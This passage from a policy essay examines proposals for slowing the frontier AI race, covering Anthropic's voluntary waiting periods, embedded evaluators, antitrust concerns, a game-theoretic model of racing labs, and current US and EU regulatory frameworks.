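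It is less clear whether the 14-day wait depends on who is ahead. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage that applies the wait to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". If OpenAI took a clear lead and Anthropic's next model only narrowed the gap, Anthropic might not have to wait.

The proposed law has a similar ambiguity, because its waiting period would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". If this means greater than any rival's, only the leader would wait, and followers could use the time to catch up. If it means greater than those of the company's own previous model, the rule passes the test, because every lab would wait, whoever was ahead.

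These steps are also small. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. A 14-day wait after every advance would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström objects that Amodei would not adopt this longer wait, the part of the plan that would slow Anthropic most, unless competitors did the same.

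### Anthropic's own clause

Anthropic's leader-restraint clause may have come close to applying in November. According to Constantin, Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If that is the threshold in version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has a highly capable model. It was also ahead on public indexes. In that case, the clause would apply to Anthropic if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model.

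Amodei seems to doubt that anyone has such a large lead. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him calling six weeks a substantial delay because US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". He presents the delay as a new decision to meet a higher standard, not as a duty under the clause. Anthropic held back while it was ahead, but its existing promise may not have required it to.

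One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders would need to know Anthropic's original schedule to answer this.

### Seeing inside a rival's lab

A common limit works only if labs can tell whether their rivals are obeying it. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that a pause would require the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Amodei's main answer is embedded evaluators, who would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, check that it keeps its commitments, and report incidents.

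With enough access, an evaluator could see when a large training run starts, how much computing power goes to research, and whether staff are already using a new model to build the next one. Rivals now learn much of this months later, if at all. Regular reports would shorten the deployment lag, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that lag makes restraint harder to sustain.

This would help only if the evaluators worked in every lab and a regulator or the other labs received their reports. If Anthropic alone admits them, OpenAI may learn that Anthropic is keeping a promise, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI. The evaluators could report whether a lab is within the limit without revealing how capable its models are. That would avoid the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where labs cut their precautions when they learn they are nearly level.

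In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that voluntary evaluators would stay independent. He points out that supervisors can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so he expects evaluators who earn a fifth of that to end up applying for them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company's huge fraud came to light. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators, which answers part of this objection. A law would still need to specify who pays them and whether they can later work for the companies they inspect.

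### Does the leader benefit?

Karpf objects more broadly that the plan comes from the company that is winning. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them if they get in its way. By "winning" he mainly means commercial success, such as two profitable quarters in a row, though OpenAI was ahead on Epoch AI's index when he wrote in September. To Vima reports that David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, has similarly accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit themselves.

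A common speed limit tends to favour whoever leads when it begins. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that obey the same limit keep their relative positions, so a follower loses some of its chance to catch up. But a law would still bind Anthropic after a rival overtook it, while Anthropic could drop a voluntary experiment the same day. Karpf's objection is therefore strongest against the voluntary steps.

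One reason Amodei gives for wanting to lead is that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better safety practices, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can also set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes. If so, Anthropic could lose the lead and still keep its main way of influencing rivals.

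### Antitrust

Companies that slow down together may be breaking competition law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

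Conditional promises may carry more legal risk than unconditional ones. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement with its rivals. But if it publicly offers to slow down when they do, and they respond, the exchange could look more like an agreement. A law that gave each company its own duties would largely avoid the problem.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Most antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

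### What a common limit could achieve

The same paper estimates how much a common limit would reduce the danger. It follows three labs from the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A lab that devotes more reaches the second point sooner but has less time for safety research.

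A lab accepts another month of delay only if this removes enough danger. The paper measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. If the labs decided together, a month's delay would have to reduce this sum by at least 0.0025, to make up for receiving profits later. A racing lab demands a reduction of

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

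*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning, and *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. Discounting accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.0825. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest to win.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
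|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab adopts the best common limit alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | Differs between labs | 57% |
| All obey a common limit that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All obey the best common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

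One lab acting alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the best common limit would bring.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on when the calculation removes the contest. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the best common limit. Removing it once each lab already counts all the hazard from its own research closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

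These figures illustrate a scenario and do not forecast the real race. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and the paper sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The best common limit would nearly stop that research for years, which is far more than Amodei proposes. The limit that adds at most 12 months is more realistic, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

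### Exceptions for competitors

Six companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. None of these four measures depends on a company's rank or on what its competitors do. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

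The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, so a company that felt threatened by a rival could stop complying even without an exception for competitors. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the Accord also leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that the Accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits might still lead to more safety work. If every lab raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise their share for capability research from 50% to 75%, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work and the best common limit, the chance would be 4%.

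The EU's AI Act is legally binding and has no exception for a company whose rivals have weaker safeguards. It applies to foreign developers that put their models on the EU market. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models cover those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, so a company that falls behind does not automatically escape these duties. A bigger loophole may be the Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers think covers internal testing.

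Three US proposals would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) mentions no exception for companies whose competitors are careless. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the recent pace the leading model would change about 11 times in that period.

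Foreign competition could still lead a government to loosen such limits. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he thinks US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A US policy of suspending the limits whenever a Chinese lab came close would itself be a relaxation clause.

The danger of this depends on how much delay a limit causes. Lifland estimates that with a 60-to-90-day wait after every improvement, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later. That delay is shorter than the US lead, so the rule might last without China's agreement. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international deal.
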